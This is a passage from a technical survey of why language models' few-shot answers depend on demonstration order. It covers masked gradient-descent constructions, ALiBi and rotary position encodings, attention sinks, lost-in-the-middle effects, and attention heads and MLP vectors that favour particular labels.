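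With full attention, every layer performs one more batch step with the same weights at all positions, and the result approaches the least-squares solution. Under the mask, each position $j$ has weights of its own. After $l$ layers these are

$$w_j^{(l)}=w_j^{(l-1)}+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i\le j}\bigl(y_i-w_i^{(l-1)}x_i\bigr)x_i^{\top}.$$

The error of demonstration $i$ depends on $w_i$, which reflects only the first $i$ demonstrations. The first demonstration's weights therefore develop as if no others existed, and later positions receive errors computed from these partial fits. With enough layers and a suitable $\eta$, the weights settle at values that obey

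$$w_{j+1}=w_j+\frac{(y_{j+1}-w_jx_{j+1})\,x_{j+1}^{\top}}{\lVert x_{j+1}\rVert^2}.$$

This is single-example, or online, gradient descent. The step is now $1/\lVert x_{j+1}\rVert^2$, just large enough to fit the newest demonstration perfectly, instead of the $\eta/n$ used in the original layers. In the one-weight example, the order $A$, $B$ ends at 0 and the order $B$, $A$ ends at 1. Each value fits the last demonstration, and neither is the least-squares value of 0.20.

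With more dimensions, the newest demonstration overwrites less of the previous fit, because its update changes the weights only along its own input. But when labels conflict or contain noise, the weights keep shifting to fit the latest label. Online gradient descent normally needs steps that shrink over time, so that each new example changes the fit less. Here the step size depends only on the length of the input vector, not on how many demonstrations came before.

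Ding and colleagues tested the constructed network on noiseless linear problems with 16-dimensional inputs. With 40 demonstrations, the masked network's squared error on new queries stayed above 0.1 however many layers it had, while the error under full attention kept falling. Without noise, online descent eventually converges, but it needed more than 100 demonstrations to bring the error below 0.01. It converged even more slowly when the inputs had a large common component. Similar inputs make the updates interfere more, as the factor $x_A\cdot x_B$ in the formula for two demonstrations implies.

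These weights were built by hand. Ding and colleagues also trained 24-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention, again with 40 demonstrations per prompt. Some of these used the same weights in every layer, which brings the network closer to the hand-built construction.

| Error on new queries | Full attention in the prompt | Causal mask |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, separate layers | 0.0025 | 0.016 |
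| Linear regression, same weights in every layer | 0.0086 | 0.19 |
| Three-way classification, separate layers | 27.6% | 32.1% |
| Three-way classification, same weights in every layer | 24.1% | 27.0% |

The mask made every version worse. Yet the masked network with separate layers reached an error of 0.016 on regression, while the constructed network got stuck at 0.1 on the same kind of problem, so the masked network must have learned something better than fixed-step online descent. Akyürek and colleagues' large models also had a causal mask and came close to least squares. The derivation describes the mask's effect on one particular set of weights, and training can produce others.

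For language, Ding and colleagues pretrained T5 models from scratch in three sizes, once with full attention and once with a causal mask. The recipe was otherwise the same, which makes this a fairer comparison than the one between Flan-T5 and Llama. With five demonstrations on MMLU, the models with full attention scored 28.8%, 32.0% and 39.5%, from smallest to largest, and those with the causal mask scored 28.0%, 26.9% and 30.5%. Guessing would give 25%, so the smallest models provide little evidence, but the nine-point gap between the largest is substantial. These differences in accuracy could have causes other than order. In the synthetic tasks, shuffling the demonstrations during training helped the causal models, though full attention generally remained ahead.

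### How long earlier examples keep their influence

Fixed-step online descent implies that new examples soon override old ones. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) observed something different in small transformers trained on functions of two variables. Each training sequence was either all linear or all quadratic. At test time, a prompt could contain up to 20 linear examples, followed by up to 20 quadratic ones and a quadratic query.

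Adding linear examples at the start increased the error. Adding quadratic examples reduced it, but each helped less than the one before. When there were few quadratic examples, the first few linear ones caused most of the increase in error. With more quadratic examples, the error rose more steadily with the number of linear ones. A learner that fits each new example perfectly would be unlikely to depend on the number of earlier examples in this way, so the result looks more like pooling all the evidence.

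However, the study doesn't strictly measure order sensitivity. The query always belonged to the second task, and Rød and colleagues never moved the misleading examples to the end of the same prompt. Misleading examples anywhere in the prompt would also reduce the accuracy of a rule that ignores order, such as ridge regression.

Training affected how much the old examples kept influencing predictions. Models trained on linear functions first and quadratic ones afterwards recovered fastest from the switch to quadratic examples, while models trained on a random mix of the two recovered least. However, the models trained on linear functions first did much worse when the switch went from quadratic to linear. All the models had the same architecture, so these differences must come from the learned weights.

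If gradient descent uses a fixed step size, the last few demonstrations should have the same effect whether 10 or 100 came before them. Chung and colleagues found low order sensitivity in classification with many demonstrations, which fits averaging or a shrinking step size better than a fixed one. In reasoning tasks, they found that results varied more across orders as demonstrations were added. They interpret this as a sign that in-context learning, like sequential training, depends on the path taken through the demonstrations. But neither a fixed nor a shrinking step size explains by itself why the variation should grow. Order could also increase the variation without any gradient descent, by influencing an early part of a long chain of written reasoning and so changing what follows.

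### In-context learning compared with real fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues had claimed that in-context learning resembles fine-tuning the language model itself on the examples in prompt order. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) point out that the argument that batch gradient descent ignores order therefore doesn't apply to this version, but they still reject the evidence for it.

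One problem is the similarity measure. Dai and colleagues compared how the demonstrations and fine-tuning each changed an attention layer's output, but they first scaled all the output vectors to length 1. Let $z$ be the output without demonstrations or fine-tuning, and suppose the two methods add unrelated random vectors $r$ and $r'$, each with three times the squared length of $z$. Both new outputs are then twice as long as $z$, and after scaling, the first change is

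$$\frac{z+r}{2\lVert z\rVert}-\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}=\frac{r-z}{2\lVert z\rVert}.$$

The second is the same with $r'$ in place of $r$. Both contain $-z$, so their cosine similarity is 1/4 even though the methods have nothing in common. That is higher than either of the averages Dai and colleagues reported. The score depends on the size of the random changes, so 1/4 is not a universal baseline, but this example makes those averages hard to interpret. Without the scaling, the average in Deutch and colleagues' own runs with the 1.3-billion-parameter model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

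They also applied the corrected measure to a network with random weights, which can't learn in context. The random network averaged 0.088 over five datasets, and the trained model averaged 0.086. On a second measure, which compares changes in attention scores, the trained model scored higher, at 0.22 against 0.15. The similarity in attention outputs evidently comes from something other than in-context learning.

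Deutch and colleagues identify a deeper mismatch, which they call layer causality. When a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, but in fine-tuning, the gradient for a layer passes back through all the later layers. To remove this difference, they designed a version of gradient descent that processes one token at a time. It projects each layer's output onto the vocabulary, much as the logit lens does, and trains the layer on that early prediction alone.

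The average similarity of attention outputs rose from 0.102 to 0.167, and that of the changes in attention scores from 0.267 to 0.336. Both remain low, and some of the gain might come from the new method's larger updates. Neither measure compares how the two methods respond to reordering. The equation of Shen and colleagues suggests that the right test for sequential versions is whether each reordering moves the answer to each query in the same direction and by the same amount in both methods. Their experiment compared only the overall size of the movements.

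### Averaging one demonstration at a time

The sequential account also inspired a way to remove order sensitivity. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Batch-ICL*, liken an ordinary prompt to training with a batch size of one, because under the causal mask each demonstration's contribution depends on those before it. Their method enlarges the batch:

1. The model processes each demonstration in a separate prompt, followed by the query.
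2. At a chosen layer, the method averages the attention outputs at the last position over all these prompts.
3. It inserts the average at the same layer while the model processes the query without demonstrations, and the later layers produce the answer.

Because the method takes an average, its answer doesn't depend on the order of the demonstrations. With four demonstrations, it raised mean accuracy over five classification tasks from 45.6% to 54.5% in Llama 2 7B and from 55.2% to 58.7% in Llama 2 13B. On SST-2, with two to five demonstrations, it beat 60% to 90% of the possible orders.

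These gains are weak evidence for the gradient-descent account. Any method that processes the demonstrations separately and combines them symmetrically would remove the effect of order, and averaging several noisy predictions often improves accuracy, regardless of how they were produced. Zhang and colleagues also used 300 extra labelled examples to choose the layer. More than half of the smaller model's total gain came from one paraphrase task, where accuracy rose from 40.5% to 66.9%. About two thirds of the pairs in that dataset are paraphrases, so always answering "paraphrase" would score about the same.

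An extended version repeats the averaging in later layers, so that every demonstration can affect how the model processes every other one, still without a preferred order. In the smaller Llama 2, accuracy on SST-2 rose from 58.8% with one round of averaging to 67.8% with ten. Zhang and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each test example, which inflates both figures. The improvement is still consistent with Bakalova and colleagues' finding that demonstrations in Gemma-2 were more useful when they could inform one another.

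### Exact weight updates that are not a learning rule

One recent line of work obtains an exact equivalence between a prompt and a change of weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider an attention layer followed by an MLP whose first weight matrix is $W$. Let $A(x)$ be the attention output for the query alone and $A(C,x)$ the output with the context $C$. The MLP gives the same result without the context if its weights change by

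$$\Delta W=\frac{W\bigl(A(C,x)-A(x)\bigr)A(x)^{\top}}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^2}.$$

Multiplying this matrix by $A(x)$ gives $W(A(C,x)-A(x))$, which is exactly what the context would have added. If the context grows one token at a time, $\Delta W$ changes with each token, and Dherin and colleagues write these changes as steps of online gradient descent with a loss that also changes at every token.

The online form does not imply order sensitivity. As Dherin and colleagues acknowledge, any sequence of additions to a matrix can be written as gradient descent on suitably chosen losses. The final $\Delta W$ depends on order only if $A(C,x)$ does. In a single attention layer without position encodings, $A(C,x)$ does not depend on order, so reordering the context changes the individual steps but not the final $\Delta W$. With linear attention and suitable weights, the steps add up to one batch step on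 a least-squares loss.

The update also differs for every query, because $x$ appears throughout the formula. Fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all queries, and Shen and colleagues' definition requires the same. The exact equivalence is therefore compatible with their argument, and by construction it is as sensitive to order as the model.

*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the identity to all token positions, to later layers and to networks with normalisation. Each position gets its own update, much as each had its own weights in Ding and colleagues' analysis. In later layers, the mask can make $\Delta W$ depend on order. Innocenti and Achour confirmed the identity in a five-layer transformer trained on linear regression but did not vary the order of the examples.

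Dherin and colleagues also describe parts of a prompt as operators acting on the weights, and propose studying whether these operators commute, that is, give the same result in either order. Measuring how far two demonstrations fail to commute in a pretrained model would make the identity a description of order sensitivity, but would not explain why the learned weights favour one label over another.

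## Position encodings, attention sinks and the pull of the first and last tokens (2023–2026)

A model may favour a label because of the label's position in the prompt. If attention to label words works like logistic regression, a head that adds a fixed bonus to the attention score at each position shifts the log-odds between two labels by the difference between their bonuses. The position encoding is the most direct source of such a bonus.

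### How position enters an attention score

GPT-2 and GPT-3 add a learned position vector $p_t$ to each token's starting vector $e_t$. Leaving out normalisation and scaling, the first layer's score between positions $t$ and $s$ is

$$(e_t+p_t)^{\top}M(e_s+p_s)=e_t^{\top}Me_s+e_t^{\top}Mp_s+p_t^{\top}Me_s+p_t^{\top}Mp_s ,$$

where $M$ combines the query and key matrices. The first term compares content with content. The last depends only on the two positions, so it acts as a fixed bonus for slot $s$. Training can make this bonus favour early, late or middle slots.

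ALiBi (attention with linear biases) favours recent tokens by design. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, introduced it so that models could handle longer texts than those they had trained on. It leaves the token vectors alone and subtracts a penalty for distance from each score:

$$\text{score}_{t,s}=\frac{q_t\cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_k}}-m\,(t-s).$$

The slope $m$ differs between heads and stays fixed during training. In a layer with eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256.

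Suppose the label "foo" is 20 tokens further back than "bar" and their content scores are equal. A head with slope 1/8 lowers the score of "foo" by 20/8 = 2.5 nats relative to "bar", so "foo" gets $e^{-2.5}$, or about 8%, of the attention that "bar" gets. A head with slope 1/256 lowers it by only 0.08 nats, so "foo" gets about 92% as much attention as "bar".

With three "foo" demonstrations followed by one "bar", the last label outweighs the other three combined if each demonstration scores at least 0.61 nats higher than the one before. At 20 tokens per demonstration, this requires a slope above about 1/33. Five of the eight heads have slopes that steep, so ALiBi alone could produce the kind of recency bias that Zhao and colleagues found. However, GPT-3 doesn't use ALiBi, and a trained head can offset the penalty with a higher content score.

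The penalty also makes format matter because it depends on distance in tokens, not in demonstrations. Adding five template tokens to each demonstration widens the penalty gap between neighbouring labels by 0.63 nats in the head with slope 1/8. A longer query doesn't change this gap because it moves every label back by the same distance.

### When rotary scores fall with distance

The rotary encoding of the Llama and Qwen models splits the query and key vectors into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. It turns each arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. If the $i$-th pair turns by $g_i$ radians per token and $r=t-s$ is the distance between the tokens, the score before scaling is

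$$\sum_i \lVert q^{(i)}\rVert\,\lVert k^{(i)}\rVert\cos(\varphi_i-g_i r),$$

where $\varphi_i$ is the angle between the two arrows before any turning. The token positions enter only through their distance. In the standard version, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000.

If every $\varphi_i$ is zero, all the cosines start at 1 and fall out of step as the distance grows, so their sum tends to shrink. The inventors of the encoding described this as long-term decay and supported it with an upper bound, which *CoCA* (2023) restates as

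$$|\text{score}|\le\Bigl(\max_i|h_{i+1}-h_i|\Bigr)\sum_{j=0}^{d/2-1}|S_{j+1}(r)| .$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The numbers $h_i$ depend on the contents of those vectors, and the sums $S_j$ depend only on the distance $r$. The right-hand side tends to fall as $r$ grows, but it is only an upper limit. The score itself may not fall, because it may already be far below that limit.

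In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) tested the claim that attention scores decay with distance. Scores fell with distance when every entry of the query and key vectors was 1, but not when the entries were drawn at random from a normal distribution, which makes the expected score zero at every distance. They also proved that for any query vector and any chosen distance, some key vector makes the score highest at exactly that distance. For example, if a pair turns by 0.01 radians per token and starts with $\varphi=0.6$, its cosine is 0.83 at distance 0, 0.92 at 20 tokens and 1 at 60 tokens. A head that relies on this pair gives a higher score to a label 60 tokens away than to one 20 tokens away.

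Trained models use this freedom. In the first layer of Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found a previous-token head, the kind the induction circuit needs, that relies on the fastest-rotating pairs of dimensions. In their idealised version, every key is the same vector and the query is that vector rotated back by one step, so the attention score is highest for the previous token.

Most of Gemma's heads relied mainly on slow pairs, which the authors suspect carry meaning. Over 20 tokens, the slowest pair turns by only 0.002 radians, which hardly changes its contribution. The rotary encoding therefore does not force a recency bias on a short few-shot prompt, although a head can learn one by using faster pairs. In long texts, the fastest-turning dimensions may help little with retrieval. *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (Chiang and Yogatama,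 2025) found that these dimensions did not help three language models answer questions about long texts.

### How early tokens gain influence across layers

Each layer can give more weight to recent tokens while the network as a whole gives more weight to early ones. In the table's example, two single-token demonstrations, A and B, precede a single-token query, Q, and every token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. The table gives the share of each starting vector in Q's final vector.

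| | A | B | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attention layer | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Two attention layers | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Two layers, each half attention and half residual stream | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

With two layers, A can reach Q by three routes: directly in the first layer, directly in the second, or through B. B has two routes and Q has one. The residual stream preserves more of Q's own vector, which produces a small U-shape. The residual stream also narrows A's lead over B but does not reverse it.

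Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, analysed this accumulation in deeper networks. Their theory covers networks with one attention head per layer, no MLPs and no residual stream. It also assumes that the query and key matrices, and the products of the value matrices, stay bounded. These assumptions ensure that every token the mask allows receives a minimum amount of attention. As depth increases, the first token's share of the final vector then approaches 1. A sliding window, which lets each token attend only to a fixed number of recent ones, slows this process but doesn't prevent it.

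They then added the ALiBi penalty, which works against the mask. A token $x$ positions back can reach the current position through $t+1$ layers by $\binom{t+x}{x}$ routes, and the penalties along every route add up to $mx$. Its total influence is therefore proportional, up to constant factors, to

$$\binom{t+x}{x}e^{-mx},\qquad\text{which peaks near}\qquad x^*=\frac{t}{e^m-1}.$$

A steeper slope moves the peak toward recent tokens, and more layers move it toward the start. With 25 layers, the peak is about 37 tokens back for a slope of 1/2 and about 180 tokens back for 1/8. In a 100-token prompt, the beginning would therefore have the most influence in a network with slope 1/8 throughout, even though each layer gives the nearer of two labels 20 tokens apart about twelve times as much weight as the farther one.

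These numbers are only a rough guide to real models. An ALiBi model uses different slopes in different heads, and differences in content scores, which are part of the constant factors, could move the peak. Wu and colleagues predict a similar but weaker competition for the rotary encoding, assuming that a head uses only the slowest-rotating pair and that its query and key arrows start out nearly aligned.

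To test the predictions, they trained small attention-only networks on sequences of eight labelled items. At least one item, placed at random, belonged to the same class as the query. They then put the same item at two positions and measured how accuracy changed when the correct label moved from one position to the other. Deeper networks favoured the earlier position more strongly with every encoding. ALiBi reduced this preference more than the rotary encoding did, as predicted. This test comes closer to measuring order sensitivity than most, because the two items match the query equally well and differ only in position.

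Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, added the residual stream. They describe each layer as a mixture

$$R^{(t)}=(1-\lambda_t)I+\lambda_tA^{(t)},$$

where $I$ leaves every token's vector unchanged, $A^{(t)}$ moves information between tokens, and $\lambda_t$ is the weight of attention in layer $t$. Multiplying these matrices across layers gives each token's total influence on the last position. The mask shifts influence toward the start. A stronger residual stream shifts it toward the end, as does any encoding that favours recent tokens. In this model, influence collapses onto the first token at unlimited depth only if the sum of the $\lambda_t$ is infinite.

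They estimated $\lambda_t$ from the activations of pretrained models and compared the predicted influence of each position with measurements in 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average discrepancy was 0.09 when the theory included the residual stream and 0.62 when it didn't. The theory with the residual stream therefore describes the overall pattern well, but it doesn't explain why training produced these attention matrices, because it takes them from trained networks.

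### Attention sinks

Trained models give the first token much of their attention for a different reason. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. By this measure, 99% of heads in Llama-3-8B had one, and 91% still did when the input was random tokens. But the first token's value vector was much smaller than those of other tokens, so attending to it added little to the output.

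An attention sink lets a head do almost nothing. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker. In a typical prompt, Llama 3.1 405B put almost 80% of its attention on the start marker. Removing the marker from Gemma's input made attention more even, and changing a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", then altered the vectors of other tokens much more. Sinks limit how much information tokens exchange, so they may also limit how much one demonstration changes the vectors of the next.

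Heavy attention to the first position is therefore not evidence that the model relies on the first demonstration. Most prompts open with a start marker or a template word, whose vector is the same however the demonstrations are ordered. Reordering changes the sink token only when the prompt begins with the text of a demonstration, and even then the token's small value vector limits the direct effect.

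The sink can still change how much a head raises one label over another. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the sink, 5% to "foo" and 15% to "bar", and full attention to a label would raise its logit by 4 nats. The head then moves the margin 0.4 nats toward "bar". If the sink's share falls to 40% and the ratio between the labels stays the same, they get 15% and 45%, and the shift grows to 1.2 nats. The sink's share therefore changes the size of the shift, while the ratio between the labels determines which one gains.

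Wu and colleagues relate sinks to the way the mask concentrates influence on early tokens. This fits a finding by Gu and colleagues, who saw sinks spread over several opening tokens when they let those tokens attend to one another. But sinks emerge only during training, after 1,000 to 2,000 steps in a 60-million-parameter model. Similar models developed them with every position encoding tested, and also with no position encoding.

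The training data could also move attention sinks. When the first two tokens of every training sequence were random, the sink shifted mainly to the second token. Replacing softmax with a function whose weights need not sum to 1 nearly eliminated sinks in models of up to a billion parameters. The mask gives the first token a special role, but models learn to form the sink because softmax forces each head to attend somewhere.

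### Lost in the middle

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) first measured the combined effect of such preferences in long prompts in *Lost in the Middle*. They gave models 10, 20 or 30 short passages, one of which contained the answer to a question, and varied that passage's position. Accuracy was usually highest when the passage came first or last. When it was in the middle of 20 or 30 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell below the 56.1% it reached with no passages. With only the relevant passage, it reached 88.3%.

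The U-shape appeared both in MPT-30B-Instruct, which uses ALiBi, and in LongChat-13B, which uses a rotary encoding, so neither encoding is necessary for it. Models that applied full attention to the input were fairly robust to position as long as the input was no longer than those used in training. This is consistent with a role for the mask, although these models also differed in other ways. Retrieving a value from a list of random keys was easier for some models, and Claude-1.3 did it almost perfectly at every position.

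The U-shape does not fit all later models. *HELMET* (2024) tested retrieval at six depths in contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with text near the end of the input, and in long inputs they often retrieved facts from the middle better than from the beginning. Some models, such as Llama 3, still tended to favour the beginning.

Retrieval tests are also an imperfect guide to few-shot prompts. In a retrieval test, only one passage is relevant, whereas every demonstration in a few-shot prompt is relevant, and the demonstrations can favour different labels. A model could read all of them accurately and still give too much weight to the last demonstration's label. The U-shape resembles the clustering of prompts by their first and last demonstrations that Pham and colleagues found, but neither pattern shows which label the model favours.

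### Moving the whole block of demonstrations

Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moved a block of five demonstrations to different positions without changing their order. They placed it at the start or end of the system prompt, which contains general instructions, or at the start or end of the user's message, which contains the query. Only the last placement puts the demonstrations after the query. The table gives average accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test for ten models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

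| Place of the demonstrations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 33.6% |
| Start of system prompt | 68.9% |
| End of system prompt | 69.5% |
| Start of user message | 68.7% |
| End of user message, after the query | 45.2% |

The three placements before the query differed by less than three points in pairwise tests, and none of the differences was statistically significant. All three placements were significantly better than putting the demonstrations after the query. Cobbina and Zhou report that demonstrations at the start of the prompt gave the most accurate and stable answers on average across all their tests, though no placement was best for every model and task. On MMLU, the start had no clear advantage over the other two placements before the query.

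The causal mask is one possible explanation for the drop. When the demonstrations come last, the query's tokens can't attend to them, so the model encodes the question without any information from the examples. The prompt also ends on a completed example instead of an unanswered question, which could make a different continuation likely. However, Cobbina and Zhou found that on arithmetic problems, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 benefited from demonstrations placed after the query.

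Even when average accuracy stayed the same, individual answers could change. In natural-language inference, moving the block of demonstrations from the start of the user message to the start of the system prompt changed more than 20% of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3's answers, but fewer than 10% of the 70-billion-parameter model's. Sensitivity to the block's position differs from sensitivity to the order of the demonstrations within it. Under ALiBi, for example, moving the whole block further back lowers every label's attention score by the same amount, so attention shifts from the labels to the surrounding text, but the labels keep their shares relative to one another, which reordering the demonstrations would change.

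### Architecture or training data

An untrained network has no learned preferences, so any position bias in it must come from the architecture. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, measured how strongly each input token affected the last position in a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights. The influence was U-shaped, highest for the first and last tokens, and nearly the same with and without the rotary encoding. The encoding rotates query and key vectors, but random vectors have no preferred direction, so the rotation makes no difference on average. Attention is spread almost evenly over the tokens the mask allows.

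For $H$ layers with an attention share of $\alpha$, the predicted influence at relative position $x$, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, is

$$(1-\alpha)^H\delta(1-x)+\sum_{r=1}^{H}\binom{H}{r}\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{H-r}\frac{(\ln 1/x)^{r-1}}{(r-1)!}.$$

The first part is a spike at the final token, which arises because the residual stream preserves that token's own vector. In the second part, the first term stays constant as $x$ increases and the others fall. A few-shot prompt ends with the query, so the spike is at the colon after the query, not at the last demonstration. Among the demonstrations, the first has the most influence in the untrained network. The architecture alone therefore doesn't explain GPT-3's recency bias.

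Training can supply the missing pull toward recent text. In the pretrained version of the same Qwen2 model, Chowdhury found that the strong influence of the final token had spread over the last 10–15% of the input. The ratio between the highest and lowest influence rose from about 100 to about 1,000. Chowdhury takes this as evidence that ordinary training doesn't overcome an architectural bias. But the increase could equally mean that attending to the beginning and end helped the model predict its training text. The ratio also measures sensitivity to small changes, not accuracy.

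Experiments with controlled training data suggest that what the model learns plays a large role. In the small networks of Wu and colleagues, accuracy was U-shaped only when the matching item in training was always first or last, and only when the network had a position encoding. Networks with a causal mask but no position encoding could learn to favour the first position but not the last. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), which shares its main title with the study by Liu and colleagues, reports a similar result in GPT-2 models trained from scratch on memory tasks. Recall was nearly perfect when the only task was to recall a whole list, but a U-shape emerged when the models also had to learn a task that required short-term memory.

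Further training can also weaken the bias. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) reports that Mistral-7B lost much less information from the middle of its context after training on synthetic questions whose answers depended on short segments of long texts. The training changed only the weights, so the mask and the rotary encoding alone do not determine how much information is lost.

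## Attention heads and MLP vectors that produce label and recency bias (2024–2026)

Position bias must therefore lie partly in the learned weights, and two studies from 2024 looked for it in individual components. The first found a few attention heads that select between two arbitrary labels, and showed that they are biased toward later demonstrations. The second searched for heads and MLP vectors that favour a particular label regardless of the query, and switched off those it found.

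### Heads for "foo" and heads for "bar"

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, tested Llama-7B and GPT-J on five sentence-classification datasets with the labels "foo" and "bar". Each prompt had two demonstrations of one class, then two of the other, then a query from the second class. They ranked heads in the deep layers by how much accuracy fell when the head was set to zero, and by how much the head's output directly raised the log-probability of the predicted label. In each model, six heads for "foo" and six for "bar" were in the top ten of both rankings. These 12 heads are about 1% of the heads in Llama-7B and 3% in GPT-J.

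| Accuracy | All heads | Without the "foo" heads | Without the "bar" heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, correct label "foo" | 86.0% | about 0% | 99.3% |
| Llama-7B, correct label "bar" | 89.0% | 99.2% | 35.4% |
| GPT-J, correct label "foo" | 81.4% | 10.6% | 98.9% |
| GPT-J, correct label "bar" | 94.1% | 99.9% | 51.4% |

Ablating the six heads for the correct label cut accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%, averaged over the four rows. But every query in a row has the same correct label, so these figures measure how often the model outputs one word rather than how well it tells the classes apart. Ablating the "foo" heads moves answers toward "bar", which lowers accuracy when "foo" is correct and raises it when "bar" is correct.

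A toy prompt from Yu and Ananiadou shows how such a head might select a label. Given `love: bar like: bar eight: foo two: foo one:`, GPT-2 Large answers "foo". They applied the logit lens to one important head's vectors at each position. At the first "bar", the value vector (after the output matrix) decoded to words such as "BAR" and "Bars", while the key vector decoded to words such as "love" and "happiness". At the last "foo", the value vector decoded to "foo" and the key vector to "three", "two" and "twelve". The query vector at the final colon decoded to a mixed list that included "one" and "first".

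In this account, shallower layers first gather text at each label position, as in the anchor hypothesis. The query and key matrices then score how similar that text is to the text at the final position, while the value and output matrices extract the label. The more similar a demonstration is to the query, the more of its label the head copies.

Yu and Ananiadou tested what changes when the answer flips by swapping the labels in the demonstrations, which made "bar" correct instead of "foo". The "foo" heads' attention to "foo" fell by 22% in Llama and 43% in GPT-J, and the "bar" heads' attention to "bar" rose by 91% in Llama and 86% in GPT-J. The label information in the value vectors moved in the opposite direction, so the shift in attention must have caused the flip.

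That shift could come from recency rather than similarity. The correct label always belonged to the last two demonstrations, so a head that attends to late labels would show the same change. The "foo" heads also seem biased toward the word itself. In Llama they put about 0.58 of their attention on "foo" and 0.11 on "bar" even when "bar" was the correct label and "foo" came first. Sun and colleagues provide better evidence that attention to label words decides the answer. In their experiment, swapping attention between the two labels reversed most of Mistral-7B's answers.

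### One formula for majority-label and recency bias

Both biases follow from this account, much as they do for an induction head that divides its attention between matching labels. Suppose a head's score for label position $i$ is the sum of a similarity and a positional term $r_i$. Let $F$ and $B$ be the sets of "foo" and "bar" positions, and suppose the query has similarity $m_F$ to every "foo" demonstration and $m_B$ to every "bar" demonstration. The softmax then gives

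$$\log\frac{\sum_{i\in F}\alpha_i}{\sum_{i\in B}\alpha_i}=m_F-m_B+\log\frac{\sum_{i\in F}e^{r_i}}{\sum_{i\in B}e^{r_i}} .$$

The last term is the same for every query. If position makes no difference, it equals $\log(n_F/n_B)$, where $n_F$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of demonstrations with each label, so it favors the more frequent label.

If the positional term rises by 0.3 with each demonstration, the order "bar", "bar", "foo", "foo" favours "foo" by 0.6 nats, and the reverse order favours "bar" by the same amount.

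Yu and Ananiadou tested their explanation of majority-label bias by removing the last "foo" demonstration. Total attention to "foo" in the "foo" heads fell, and attention to "bar" in the "bar" heads rose. This is weak support, because a softmax makes such a change almost inevitable. They also tried to correct the bias by adding weight to the rarer label's contribution, which reduced the change in accuracy caused by a missing demonstration by 29% in Llama and 15% in GPT-J.

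### Reversing the demonstrations

The recency test is more informative than the label exchange because it separates the effect of position from that of similarity. Yu and Ananiadou moved the two "foo" demonstrations from the end to the beginning without changing the query, so "foo" was still the correct label. The "foo" heads then attended less to "foo", and the "bar" heads attended more to "bar".

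Recomputing the attention scores without the positional term lowered attention to the nearer labels and raised attention to the farther ones, so the positional term favours late labels in these heads. The rotary encoding doesn't make this preference inevitable on a short prompt, so training must have produced it.

They then fed the output of the 12 corrected heads directly into the final vector and compared accuracy across the original order and three others. The standard deviation of accuracy fell by 23.4% in Llama and 10.6% in GPT-J, but remained at about 24 and 34 percentage points. The standard deviation of the same heads' attention scores fell more, by 40.1% and 37.7%. Much of the order effect must therefore reach the answer in some other way.

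Yu and Ananiadou attribute the rest to the shallow layers. By the time the deep heads form their query vectors, the final position already mixes the query with the demonstrations, and nearby demonstrations may contribute more. Suppose the mixture is 60% query, 30% the last two demonstrations and 10% the first two. For a query of the "foo" class, the final position holds 90% "foo" material when the "foo" demonstrations come last, but only 70% when they come first. Even a head with no positional preference would match "foo" less well in the second case. Under a causal mask, the key vectors at the label positions can also differ between the two orders.

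This explanation is plausible, but the paper reports no intervention in the shallow layers to test it. The correction is also imperfect. Rotary encoding doesn't represent position as a separate number that can be subtracted, and removing the rotation makes a head compare its vectors in a way it never did in training. Writing the correction directly into the final vector bypasses every later layer, so those layers still respond to the original, biased outputs.

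### MLP vectors that favour a label word

A model can prefer certain label words even when the prompt contains no demonstrations, and heads that copy labels from demonstrations can't explain this. In *UniBias*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of this preference in the MLPs of Llama-2 7B. Without using any prompt, they applied the logit lens to each MLP vector, kept those with a label word among their ten highest-ranked tokens, and added up the logits that these vectors give to each label word.

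The sum was higher for "positive" than for "negative", and the model also answered "positive" more often when it judged SST-2 reviews without demonstrations. Both differences were larger for "good" and "bad". For "satisfied" and "disappointed", the sum was higher for "disappointed", and the model chose that answer more often.

Three pairs of words are a small sample, and the sum leaves out the weight that each MLP vector gets in an actual prompt. The sum still agrees with the model's answers, which suggests that the weights don't change the result much, at least for these words.

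*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) suggests why MLPs in particular might favour some tokens. In networks with random weights, MLPs alone produced a strong preference for a few tokens, while attention alone produced none. Combining the two produced a stronger preference than MLPs alone. The tendency to prefer some tokens therefore seems to exist before training, though training must still determine which ones a finished model prefers.

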